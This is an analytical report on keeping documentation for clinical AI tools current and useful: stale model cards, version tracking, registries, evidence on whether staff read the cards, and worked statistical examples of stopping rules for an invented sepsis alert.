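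*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI tools at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study, yet none of the tools maintained its validation performance. Calibration often declined before the ability to rank patients did. The decline was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late inputs, than with changes in the patient population. Hospitals can measure missing and late inputs immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses may take weeks to arrive. A study of four anonymous tools cannot show how common such decline is, and its observational design cannot prove the cause. The findings are still a good reason to record data-feed changes, even when the vendor has changed nothing.

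A card can state in advance which results call for a new test. Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, give an illustrative card for a tool that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease. It requires quarterly reviews, and revalidation if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls from the claimed 0.78 to below 0.72. The prevalence rule is ambiguous, since a 10% shift from a prevalence of 20% could mean a rise to 22% or to 30%. The card also sets no limit for poor calibration, which was often the earliest sign of trouble in Kopanitsa's tools.

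### How a card goes stale

In the invented sepsis example, 2% of the hospital's patients have sepsis, and the card lists the alert's sensitivity as 80%, its specificity as 90% and its PPV as 14%. In March, a consultant worried about missed cases asks the IT department to lower the threshold, and nobody tells the owner. If sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%, the tool finds 18 of the 20 sepsis cases in every 1,000 patients instead of 16, but false alarms double from 98 to 196. At 50 admissions a day, staff receive about 11 alerts daily instead of six.

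In June, an analyst measures a positive predictive value (PPV) of 8%, compares it with the 14% on the card and concludes that the model has deteriorated. The PPV fell because staff had lowered the threshold, so the hospital could spend weeks pursuing the vendor over a fault that does not exist. It would be more dangerous to miss a real decline, which could happen if staff had raised the threshold, because the PPV would normally have gone up. A one-line entry with the date and both thresholds would have warned the analyst that the figures were not comparable.

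A card can also describe a newer version of a model than the one a hospital runs. Some organisations were slow to leave version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, and a card for version 2 would have shown a PPV nearly twice as high as their own. A hospital therefore needs to keep the card for the version it runs, even after the developer issues a newer one.

### When the model behind a generative tool changes

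An AI scribe's vendor and the company that supplies its language model can each change their part of the product on their own servers, without the hospital installing anything. The vendor may also rewrite the instructions it sends to the model. The notes could then change overnight while the product's name and the hospital's card stay the same. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier for any scribe they tested. Without one, a hospital would struggle to match a change in its notes to a change in the software.

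*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), covers two general-purpose chat tools that staff may use with patient information. Neither could search the web during the review, so their knowledge was out of date. VA has since reported that web search is available in one of them, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Documentation written during the review would now be wrong about one of that tool's main limitations.

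The inspectors also found that VA had no way to identify AI-generated notes, so it could not readily look for patterns of error. Staff shared prompts for the tools in an internal library, where the inspectors counted 135 prompts, including 79 clinical ones. VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or their output. It had classed its ambient scribe as high-impact, which triggered testing before launch and human oversight, but had not done the same for the chat tools that staff used for similar work. VA's under secretary for health agreed with the inspectors' recommendation to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact.

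A hospital that gets no notice of changes from its vendor can look for them by running the same scripted consultations through the scribe every month. This would catch only large changes. Fox and colleagues found a failure in 31% of notes. Starting from that rate, a set of 100 consultations would probably reveal a rise to 50% but not to 35%. Scripts that have caused a serious error before are worth including every time.

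### Model inventories

A model inventory lists the AI tools a hospital runs, with an owner and a status for each. It should also match each card to the version in use. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* recommends that hospitals list versions as well as tools and set up a process for accepting or declining vendors' updates. Hospitals should also record which version contributed to each examination, so that they can find the scans to recheck if a version proves faulty. An entry for the invented sepsis alert might look like this:

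| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status and location | In use, emergency department, adults only |
| Owner | Lead sepsis nurse; deputy in the informatics team |
| Version in use | 2.1, since 3 March 2026 |
| Card on file | Developer's card for version 2.1 |
| Threshold | 40; last changed 3 March 2026 |
| Data feeds | Laboratory results, vital signs, medication |
| Last local test | September 2026: PPV 14% |
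| Next review | 1 March 2027, or after any trigger event |

The developer's card cannot replace this entry. CHAI's template has fields for the version, release date and maintenance, but none for the tool's owner at the hospital or the hospital's next review date, which a developer cannot know. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that hospitals should publish some of these details for consequential tools, including the owner, important updates and the date or event that will trigger the next review. Outsiders could then see when a review was overdue.

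Apparently no one has published a count of how many hospital inventories are complete, but the VA case is not encouraging. Harris (2025), in *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*, testified for Congress's audit office that VA's inventory lacked some required information and contained errors. In December 2023, the office had asked VA to correct the inventory, but VA had not done so by September 2025. Meanwhile, the number of AI uses VA reported grew from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024. The inventory covers all of VA's AI, not only clinical tools, and the finding does not show how many entries were wrong. But VA had a legal duty to keep its inventory, which private hospitals do not share.

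HIT Consultant reports that 22% of hospitals in a survey by the market research firm Black Book were highly confident that they could give regulators or payers a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days. The figure was 15% among organisations with only one or two facilities. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical request, so they are weak evidence of how good the records are.

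Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the staff time upkeep takes. As a rough guide, if checking a tool took three hours each quarter, a hospital with 52 algorithms, the number Duke had in 2022, would need 624 hours a year, or about a third of a full-time post. The hospital could check low-risk tools less often, as long as a trigger event still prompted an immediate check.

### Public registries

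With a public registry, each hospital doesn't have to ask the vendor for the same card. CHAI announced its registry in February 2025 with the technology company Avanade. Anyone can read it for free, and Healthcare Dive reports that developers don't have to be CHAI members to submit a card. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* reports that CHAI planned a mostly automated check of whether developers had filled in the card correctly, with one engineer working full-time on the registry. CHAI does not test the tool's performance.

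The page that introduces CHAI's registry gives no deadline for revising a card, so a listing could stay unchanged after the product changes. An automated check can find an empty version field, but CHAI would also need the vendor's release history to find an outdated version number.

In CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), fifteen health systems reported taking between two weeks and two months to evaluate a single tool, with much of that time spent on missing documents and repeated requests to vendors. A registry could save some of this time, though CHAI was promoting its own, and the figures may include a lot of waiting as well as staff work. The scribe company Nabla found that much of the information for its card already existed and only needed organising. But the health systems also wanted details of continuous monitoring and incident response, which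 hospitals need after launch and the cards did not cover.

Radiology has its own registry, ATLAS, which the Radiological Society of North America launched in November 2025. AuntMinnie's *RSNA expands ATLAS platform* reports that the registry holds more than 230 model and dataset cards. Each card has a permanent identifier, which a hospital can copy into its inventory to record which card it used.

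How often clinical model cards are updated when the software changes is unknown, but there are figures for Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models of all kinds. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models, with a median length of 238 words. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) compared successive versions of language models and found that the card had changed in 71% of major updates and 80% of minor ones. An edited card can still be wrong, so these figures may overstate how many cards are up to date. Clinical vendors may do better because they have paying customers and sometimes a regulator to satisfy.

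### Machine-readable cards

Staff usually have to compare the version on a card with the version in use by hand. HL7's draft *AI Transparency on FHIR* would let software do some of this work. FHIR is a standard format for exchanging health records. Suppose a scribe drafts part of a patient's record:

1. The software labels that part of the record as AI-influenced.
2. It adds a provenance record, which can state when the AI produced the text and who reviewed it.
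3. The provenance record links to an entry for the AI system, with its manufacturer, version and owner.
4. Further links lead to the model card and the instructions the model received.

If the hospital learned in September that version 3.2 of the scribe confused drug doses, it could find every record linked to that version and ask pharmacists to check them. VA could not have done this with its chat tools.

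HL7's guide does not require a specific card format, and one of its examples attaches Aidoc's CHAI card as a file. The link does not keep that file current, so software can retrieve an outdated card. The guide also does not cover how to detect AI, so a hospital depends on each product to declare its own use of AI.

The ballot on the draft had closed by the end of January 2026, according to CHAI (2026). HL7 has since made the AI label compulsory so that software does not have to search for a provenance record behind every entry. In November, the current text was still marked "not an authorized publication".

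Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes one live system, used in two German practices with about ten doctors. Its developer needed about an hour with an AI agent and then a day of implementation. The work may therefore be modest for a small product, but a hospital would need every vendor to do it. The guide does not yet cover chains of models, which matters for scribes because one model may transcribe the conversation and another draft the note. The German developer saves the transcript as a separate record with its own provenance, so that staff can tell which step introduced an error.

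### SMART and a verifiable change history

The SMART framework from Lohachab and colleagues controls who may change a card and lets outsiders verify its history. Its three main roles are a developer, who writes the card; a reviewer, who accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes, for up to ten rounds; and a publisher, who releases the card and can later withdraw it. Nobody can edit a card after publication, so a new algorithm, more input variables or new validation data requires a new card that links to the old one.

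SMART stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each card on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can alter or delete. A hospital can compute the hash of the card it received and compare it with the one on the ledger. If a vendor had quietly altered a sensitivity figure, the two hashes would not match.

Lohachab and colleagues evaluated the software with example cards on a public test network, where they ran 748 successful transactions. Each account could perform only the tasks that its role allowed, and the researchers could reconstruct a card's history from the ledger alone. The system also blocked four of five simulated attacks by an insider with special access. In the fifth, the insider granted a role to another account and used it to forge an action, but the ledger publicly recorded both steps.

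No hospital took part, and the researchers did not test whether staff would keep cards current, how much time that would take, or whether anyone would choose or use tools differently. The example card for the lung disease tool had only placeholders for independently validated results. SMART also cannot verify that a figure is true or detect that a hospital has changed a threshold, so an outdated card will still pass the hash check if nobody submits a revision.

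The platform requires the publisher to withdraw the old card before the developer can create its successor, which could confuse hospitals that update slowly. Under that rule, the organisations still running version 1 of Epic's sepsis model would have held a withdrawn card for a tool in daily use. They could still have read the card, but they could not have told from its status whether the developer had found a fault or released a newer version.

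A hospital that only wants to track its own edits could get most of the benefit from ordinary version control, which logs who changed what and when. The public ledger is more useful if the vendor, the hospital and an auditor do not want to rely on one another's records.

### What hospitals can require by contract

All these systems depend on someone reporting the change, and a contract can oblige the vendor to do so. The 15 health systems that CHAI brought together were already asking vendors similar questions, including how they monitor a tool and what happens if its performance changes. A hospital can turn those questions into contract terms:

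- notice, for example 30 days, before any new version, including a change to another company's language model or to the vendor's instructions for it
- a version identifier with every alert or note
- a revised card before each release, with the changes marked
- time to test the new version on local patients, and a right to delay or decline it
- prompt notice of faults that other hospitals find
- copies of all earlier cards, even after the contract ends

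These terms also matter for medical devices with a predetermined change control plan.

The right to delay updates will be the hardest to obtain. A vendor that runs one service for all its customers may be unable to keep an old version for a single hospital, and delaying an update may also delay a safety or security fix. A reasonable fallback is the right to switch the tool off without penalty until local testing is complete. A scribe vendor cannot give notice of a change in the underlying language model unless its own supplier does, so the hospital should ask whether the vendor's contract with that supplier requires such notice.

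Small hospitals could jointly ask for the same terms, since CHAI found that hospitals of different sizes had similar questions. The contract should also name the tool's owner as the recipient of every notice, because notices sent only to the purchasing department may never reach the person who edits the card.

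## Whether documentation changes how tools are used

A model card can help a patient only if somebody at the hospital opens it, understands it and makes a better decision because of it. Much of the evidence on whether people open and understand model cards comes from small interview studies. Effects on decisions and patient care are harder to measure, and both sides of the debate over the US repeal have made claims that go beyond their evidence.

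### Do staff open the documents?

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands between August and November 2024 for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians often described themselves as curious about AI, but many said they or their colleagues would not have time to read up on a model. They expected doctors to skip disclaimers or forget them by the time they used the tool.

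Clinicians in general may be even less willing to read documentation than those in the study. Of the 26 clinicians invited, eight declined for lack of time and ten declined without giving a reason, so the sample probably leaves out the busiest doctors. The eight who took part all worked in academic or specialist centres.

Doctors may also leave documents unread because they trust that a colleague has read them. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including clinicians, managers, IT staff and developers, for CAIDX, an EU-funded project on bringing AI into hospitals. One radiologist had no time to check the tools and assumed that somebody responsible had already checked every icon on the desktop. Goerss and colleagues think most physicians see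 themselves as users who should not have to verify a product. The researchers call this a dangerous gap in responsibility, because physicians assume that the hospital or the manufacturer has already checked the product.

The project offers little evidence on whether clinicians read a tool's documents. Its formal analysis covered only the 16 interviews from Rostock, in Germany, and the other sites compared the results with their own notes. The interviews were about introducing AI in general, so they cannot show what share of clinicians read the documents. One hospital's chief information officer did report that physicians tended to skip adapting speech recognition to their own voices. Physicians who skip a step that would make their own software work better are unlikely to read several pages about its training data.

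Some interviewees wanted information only when they had a reason to look for it. A urologist in the CAIDX interviews asked for a "More Information" button for when a result seemed doubtful. The Dutch participants also wanted the information inside the software and available at any time, with a short summary first and details on request. Low use is therefore weak evidence that a document is useless, since a doctor who opens it twice a year, each time because a result looks wrong, may get more from it than one who clicks past it every day.

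### What usage logs could have shown

HHS based its proposed repeal partly on the lack of public evidence that anyone had opened a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had led hospitals to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that its earlier assumption that the attributes would help hospitals decide whether to use a tool "was incorrect".

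A lack of public evidence supports that conclusion only if someone had the means and the time to produce it. EHR companies can count how often customers use a function. The same proposal cites the companies' own 2024 test results for a different function, which merges information from outside records into a patient's chart. Epic's customers had used it to reconcile 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million health problems. Clinicians using Oracle Health's software had rejected 2.69 million outside medications a month.

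ONC treated those figures as proof that staff used the function, and then proposed to drop that requirement too, arguing that companies would keep such a popular function anyway. Low use and popularity may each be a reasonable ground for dropping a requirement, but because ONC relied on both, it is unclear what level of use would have persuaded it to keep one.

The timing was also poor, because the proposal appeared less than a year after the attributes became compulsory. Companies' 2024 results did not cover the compulsory period, and full-year results for 2025 did not exist yet. When the final rule appeared in October 2026, the requirement had been in force for almost 22 months, long enough to ask a few large companies for a count.

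How much the missing evidence matters depends on how likely it was to appear. If common use of the attributes had only a 20% chance of producing public evidence in the first year, an observer who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that hospitals commonly used them should lower that estimate to 44%. If companies had published regular counts, raising the chance of public evidence to 90%, the estimate should fall to 9%. These percentages are invented, but the situation in December 2025 was much closer to the first case.

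ONC had one source on bedside use, the EHR Association, which wrote to the agency in April 2025 that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes. The requirement was less than four months old, and the association's members wanted it removed. The claim may still be right, since Dutch clinicians with no stake in the US rule said much the same about their own reading. But a log showing that nobody had opened the attributes would have greatly strengthened the vendors' case, and the proposal doesn't cite one. The companies may not have recorded openings, or nobody may have checked.

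According to Nonalgorithmic, one of ONC's final reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, but the proposal contained no count to support "rarely".

Even a good log would miss much of what a committee does with a document.

| Use of the attributes | What it leaves behind | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse opens them after an alert | A log entry, if the software records openings | EHR company or hospital |
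| An analyst copies them into a committee's papers | One log entry, however many members read the copy | EHR company or hospital; committee |
| A doctor asks the vendor about them | An email | Hospital and vendor |
| An informatics team adds local test results | A changed attribute | Hospital |
| A committee rejects a tool because of them | Minutes of the meeting | Hospital |

The invented hospital with six sepsis alerts a day would have about 2,200 alerts a year. If its committee opened the attributes twice a year, the log would record fewer than one opening per 1,000 alerts. An agency counting openings per alert could conclude that nobody used the attributes, even if both openings had led the committee to change the threshold.

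ONC had some reason to judge the source attributes by whether clinicians used them, because it had promoted them to clinicians. Its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), from the month before the requirement began, encouraged them to ask hospital leaders and EHR companies to "show me the source attributes!" But a doctor who followed that advice would have sent an email or raised the matter at a meeting, and neither would appear in a log of how often the attributes were opened.

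ONC's conclusion was broader than the evidence supports. Bedside staff probably read the attributes very little, but ONC had almost no evidence about whether the people who choose and oversee tools found them valuable.

### Do readers understand them?

The Dutch study also tested reactions to real formats. Mingels and colleagues described one published model as a model card, as Duke's Model Facts label and as a report following the TRIPOD+AI guideline. Every participant commented on all three in turn.

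The participants liked the first page of Model Facts most and the model card least. They thought Model Facts suited clinical use but lacked facts they wanted, such as the number of patients in the training data and which patients the developers had excluded. The TRIPOD+AI version contained more of this information, and its resemblance to a journal article reassured them. Clinicians considered class imbalance (how unevenly the training data covered different kinds of patient) important but found the TRIPOD+AI version's account of it too technical.

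This is weak evidence about which format works best. Participants saw the documents in a fixed order, so earlier ones may have influenced their opinions of later ones. The three documents also differed in layout (bullet points, prose and a table), so a participant who preferred one may simply have preferred its layout.

More importantly, the study recorded what people liked, and people can like a document they misread. One clinician could work out what the performance measures meant but could not tell whether the results were good. Mingels and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Frey and colleagues, whose participants did not understand the Model Facts label or its performance table, although the label was the most popular format in the later study.

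A proper comprehension test would give readers a label and ask them to use it. For example, the label might give a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a prevalence of 2%, and the question might be how many of the tool's next 100 alerts will be correct. The answer is about 14. A reader who answers 80 or 90 has understood the words but would badly overestimate how often the alerts are correct.

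Readers' requests are a useful guide to what documentation should include, but they need some scrutiny. Participants in the Dutch study suggested using familiar statistical terms such as "false positives" and "P values". Reporting false positives would help, but reporting P values would not, because a P value does not tell a nurse how often an alert is wrong. Clinicians also wanted to know how many patients a tool was trained on, as a sign of reliability. A large number can be falsely reassuring, because more patients do not correct a badly chosen label like the care-management product's.

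*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyzes the same 16 interviews with a somewhat different emphasis. The first analysis stressed clinicians' need for information about training data and performance. The second found that they cared less about technical transparency than about guidance on what to do with an output, and that they largely left questions of trust to their institutions. Because both papers use the same interviews, the second does not independently confirm the first.

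The two readings are compatible if clinicians want to know about training data mainly to decide whether a tool suits a particular patient. One clinician gave the example of a model that does not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30. A doctor can act on that statement at once, but would have to work out the rule from a table of the training patients' characteristics.

Goerss and colleagues compiled eight questions that potential users ask vendors. The table compares these questions with the 31 source attributes to show whether the US documents contained the information those users want.

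| Users' question | Nearest source attributes |
|---|---|
| What is the tool for? | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| What does it add to the current best method? | No direct equivalent; references to outcome studies come closest |
| How good is it? | Validity and fairness, with no set statistic |
| What data went into it? | Entry criteria, representativeness and relevance of the training data |
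| How did anyone validate it? | Source, tester, patients and method of external validation |
| Which features led to this particular output? | None |
| What are its limits? | Known risks and limitations |
| How could someone misuse it? | Tasks, situations and patients to avoid |

Six of the eight questions have a reasonable match among the attributes. If readers ignored the attributes, the main reason was more likely their length, wording or location than irrelevant topics. However, the lack of an attribute for added value is a serious omission, because an accurate alert is of little use if nurses have already noticed the patient.

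Yoo and colleagues showed 18 US heart patients sample labels for two imaginary products, both based on real ones, on a screen and asked them to think aloud. One product was a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat, and the other was software that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. Most patients liked the labels, and several wanted them to become standard. Two preferred to hear the explanation from a doctor, and one of these expected to misinterpret the written version.

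Nine patients said that a product's regulatory status raised or lowered their trust. The app had FDA clearance and the surgical software did not. Many did not understand the term "510(k)", and some seemed to stop weighing the product once they saw its status. This is risky because cleared devices seldom have published evidence on patient outcomes. The labels for the two products also differed in product type and study size (400,000 people against 1,000), so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of clearance. The researchers did not measure trust numerically.

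Readers can easily misread accuracy figures. The app's summary screen gave its accuracy as 84%, and a later screen described its PPV in plain words as correct predictions 84 times out of 100. One patient said she would probably not trust a product that was less than 75% accurate. Applied to PPV, that limit would rule out version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at all four health systems that tested it. She and three other patients also asked for an explanation of what false positives and false negatives would lead to, which is more useful than an accuracy figure.

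### Do they change decisions?

The most direct experiment comes from general machine learning. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models (43%) on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had model cards in October 2022. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, but this does not show that cards attract users, because developers have more reason to document a model that is already popular.

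The cards were also weakest on limitations and evaluation, the sections a hospital would most need. Only 17% covered limitations and 15% covered evaluation, while about 74% had a section on training. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

To test whether cards affect use, the researchers chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee who co-authored the paper wrote a detailed card for each, taking about 40 minutes and averaging almost 600 words per card. The team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart in November 2022 and compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. To allow for anything that affected the whole site, they subtracted the change among 92 similar models without new cards.

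In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. The first batch was larger, with 26 models, but showed no benefit, as downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect of the cards in the first batch, but this is unconvincing. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were available over the same holiday. With so few models, a surge of interest in one or two could have produced much of the rise in the second batch. The experiment is weak evidence that cards can increase downloads.

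Downloads are a weak guide to what a hospital would do. A developer can download a model for free, try it briefly and delete it, and an automated script can download it many times without anyone reading the model card. A hospital adopting a tool signs a contract, connects the tool to its records and trains its staff. Hospitals also often get AI from their EHR company, so they may be deciding whether to switch on one product rather than choosing among thousands.

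A rise in use is the wrong measure of success for a clinical tool's documentation. A good model card for a sepsis alert should lead some hospitals not to buy the alert, because their patients differ too much from those it was tested on. If every hospital that read the card bought the alert, the card might be promoting it rather than helping hospitals judge whether it suits their patients.

Documents can also fail to prevent misuse even when a tool's purpose is clear. Mingels and colleagues give the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. People have used it to guide decisions about first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. The AI experts in the study thought it would be safest for the software to refuse patients outside its scope. Clinicians disagreed among themselves, and one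 wanted to leave the judgement to the doctor because some people of 72 are fitter than their age suggests. A hard limit would be more suitable for a tool that nobody has tested on children than for one with an age limit of 70.

Defenders of the source attributes also made a claim about decisions when they said the real readers were purchasing and safety committees. This claim deserves the same test as ONC's. Hospitals held the relevant records, including minutes, completed checklists and contracts. A hospital that had rejected a tool, negotiated a condition or ordered a local test because of an attribute could have described the case in its comments to ONC without revealing patient data.

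The defenders were therefore better placed than ONC to produce evidence, at least for their own hospitals. Nonalgorithmic's account of the comments reports their argument but gives no example of a decision that depended on an attribute. It describes the label as evidence that a committee "could ask for", but does not say that any committee used it. Hospitals had little more than a year to build the attributes into their reviews before the comment period closed, and confidentiality clauses may have kept some of them quiet.

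The defenders have some indirect support. Hospital staff told Kim and colleagues that they looked for this kind of information when assessing tools, and the 15 health systems that CHAI brought together spent weeks trying to get missing documents from vendors, which suggests they had a use for them. But a committee may want a document only to complete its file, and Stanford held tools back mostly for local reasons that no vendor's document could have addressed. None of this evidence concerns the federal attributes themselves.

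Asking people afterwards may not show whether documentation made a difference. Participants in the CAIDX interviews often described the purchasing process as opaque and hard to reconstruct, even when they had been directly involved. One radiologist interviewed relied on unnamed others to have checked the software. If many clinicians do the same, the committee's reading of the documentation matters more, because its members may be the only people at the hospital who ever see the evidence.

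Researchers could test the claim fairly cheaply by offering committee members a choice between two invented sepsis alerts, one of which would clearly suit their hospital better. Half the participants, chosen at random, would receive the full documents, and the rest only the vendors' sales material. If the documents raised the share who chose the better alert from 50% to 70%, a study with about 90 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could receive documents without the prevalence or the threshold, to show whether those two facts affect the choice.

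### Do they change patient care?

ONC originally forecast savings by assuming that transparency would lead hospitals to adopt more sensitive sepsis models. The agency made a similar estimate for hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent.

The sepsis forecast was weak from the start because the rule accepted an AUROC alone, and a hospital might not have been able to tell from that which product was more sensitive at a workable threshold. Higher sensitivity can also bring more false alarms, so it is not always an improvement. If the savings failed to appear, the reason could equally be that the documentation contained poorly chosen information or that too few people read it.

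ONC said in its proposal that it had found no published research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. This is unsurprising after one year, and even a useful requirement could have an effect too small to find in national figures.

Suppose that good documents lead one hospital in 20 to choose a better sepsis tool, and that the tool cuts deaths among its sepsis patients from 20% to 19%. The death rate across all the hospitals would fall from 20% to 19.95%. A study comparing hospitals with and without the documents would need roughly ten million sepsis patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change, and more if it allowed for other differences between hospitals. If researchers could identify the hospitals that switched and compare them with similar ones that did not, they would need about 25,000 patients in each group. A study of purchasing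 decisions is therefore a more practical first step than a study of deaths.

An explanation may affect patients most immediately by changing how they experience their care. One man in the study by Yoo and colleagues wore a heart monitor for ten days, with instructions to press a button whenever he felt an irregular heartbeat. Nobody told him that the device analysed every heartbeat automatically and that his button presses only added extra information, so he spent the time worrying that he would miss an important one. One sentence in the instructions, or from the nurse who fitted the monitor, would have prevented that worry.

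## How tools are suspended and retired, and what part documents play

A hospital can tell that a tool is failing only if it knows how well the tool was meant to work. Model cards, approval forms and local test reports contain that information, so they could matter as much when a hospital considers stopping a tool as when it considered buying it.

### The parts of a stopping rule

A stopping rule states, before launch, which results will lead the hospital to switch a tool off. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies, asks them to specify in advance what would trigger retraining or suspension. Duke's pre-launch form asks for something similar. Setting the rule early matters because the people who review a bad result may be the ones who chose the tool, and they can attribute the result to an unusual month.

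The rule needs five parts. The entries below are for the invented sepsis alert.

| Part | Entry | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | PPV, from a doctor's review of every flagged patient's chart | Staff argue about whether the alerts seem worse |
| Floor | 10%, compared with 14% at approval | No result is ever bad enough |
| Review interval | Monthly | A fault lasts until somebody happens to notice it |
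| Person with authority to stop the tool | Lead sepsis nurse; the informatics doctor on call at night | Everyone waits for the next committee meeting |
| Plan for working without it | Nurses screen each patient by hand when they record vital signs | Staff keep relying on alerts that no longer arrive |

Shorter review intervals catch a failing tool sooner but cause more false alarms. If the alert's true PPV is still 14% and it fires 50 times a week, the weekly figure will drop below 10% by chance about one week in seven. With 200 alerts a month, the monthly figure will do so about one month in 27. A hospital that acted on every weekly drop would repeatedly switch off a working tool.

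Some outcomes are known too late for frequent checks. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, call this delay "ground truth lag" and argue that it makes staged reassessment necessary. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome in the meantime, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. For a sepsis alert, the hospital can also count the alerts on the day they occur.

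Duke assigned a committee of administrators, doctors and nurses to monitor Sepsis Watch. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke also invited the tool's users to help design the evaluation, so that they would trust later decisions to keep or drop the tool. A committee that meets monthly cannot stop a faulty alert between meetings, so somebody on duty needs the power to suspend the tool. The committee can then decide whether to bring it back.

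### Suspension, rollback and retirement

A suspension is temporary. Switching off a tool's alerts may take minutes, but nurses who have relied on them for years may have stopped doing the checks that the alerts replaced. In the 2026 validation of Epic's sepsis model by Wong and colleagues, the researchers would have preferred to run both versions of the model silently at the same time, but the four health systems depended on them for patient care.

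A hospital can hide a tool's alerts but let it keep calculating scores in the background, as in a silent trial, so that staff can see whether the fault has gone. The rule for suspending a tool should also state what result would end the suspension. Otherwise, a two-week pause could become permanent without anyone deciding to retire the tool.

*Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* discusses models that developers alter to remove the influence of particular data, for example after a patient withdraws consent. If the altered model fails its tests, the hospital should return to an earlier version and refer the problem to a safety committee. This requires a list of models, saved versions of each model and its data, and a log that nobody can overwrite. A hospital usually has none of these for a model on a vendor's servers, so it would need the vendor to restore the old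 version.

A hospital that returns to an earlier version of a model also has to restore that version's settings. At Michigan, version 1 of Epic's model triggered alerts at a score of 6, while version 2 needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases. If the hospital returned to version 1 but left the threshold at 14, the alert would probably miss many patients it used to flag. The old version may also require laboratory data in a format that the hospital has since changed.

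Retirement is permanent, so the hospital has to find everything that uses the tool's output, such as staffing rotas, standard orders and quality reports, and decide what will replace it. The public health framework also includes transferring data, recording lessons learned and explaining the retirement to the people affected. Retiring a tool may also attract more blame than keeping it. If a patient dies of sepsis a month after the hospital retires its alert, people will ask whether the alert would have caught the case, but they are much less likely to ask what nurses could have done with the hours they spent on false alarms.

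### A month below the floor

Suppose the hospital approved the invented alert at a PPV of 14%, with a floor of 10%. In one month the hospital admits 1,750 patients, and the alert flags 200 of them. Doctors review the charts and find that 15 alerts were correct, a PPV of 7.5%. At the approved PPV, they would have expected 28 correct alerts.

The standard deviation of the number of correct alerts is √(200 × 0.14 × 0.86), or 4.9. The result is 13 below expectation, or about 2.6 standard deviations. If the true PPV were still 14%, a month with 15 or fewer correct alerts would occur about once in 300 months, so the decline is probably real. A hospital with many tools should be a little more careful, because monthly checks on 52 tools would produce about two results this extreme every year by chance.

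It is less certain that the true PPV has fallen below the 10% floor. The plausible range is 4.6% to 12%, which excludes 14% but includes 10%. A tool with a true PPV of exactly 10% would have an observed PPV this low in about one month in seven.

The result justifies an immediate investigation, starting with the alert threshold, the data feeds and any change in the mix of patients. It also justifies suspending the tool during the investigation, provided that nurses can screen patients safely by hand. At 20 minutes per alert, staff spent about four and a half hours for each correct alert, compared with just under two and a half hours at the approved PPV. One month's data do not justify retiring the tool, or complaining to the vendor before the hospital has checked its own settings.

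The hospital also cannot use the 200 charts to determine how many sepsis cases the alert missed, because the missed patients are all among the other 1,550. The table compares the expected month with three ways things could have changed.

| | Expected month | Sepsis is rarer | Alert misses more cases | Laboratory feed fails for half the patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 35 | 19 | 35 | 35 |
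| Correct alerts | 28 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Missed cases | 7 | 4 | 20 | 21 |
| All alerts | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| PPV | 14% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 79% | 43% | 40% |

The PPV is 7.5% whether sepsis has become rarer or the alert is missing more cases. If sepsis is rarer, the alert finds the same share of cases as before, and the hospital may only need to decide whether it is still worth the work. If the alert is missing more cases, 20 patients a month go without a warning. The failed laboratory feed is the most worrying case, because the alert misses 21 patients while its PPV stays at 14%, so it never falls below the floor. Setting a minimum number of alerts would reveal that fault within days.

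To count missed cases, someone has to review patients the tool did not flag. A random sample of 100 of their charts would work poorly, because even if 20 of the 1,550 patients were missed cases, the sample would include none of them about a quarter of the time. It would be more efficient to search the records for every patient who had cultures taken and received antibiotics, then check which of them the alert had flagged. That search leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, a limitation Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their own definition.

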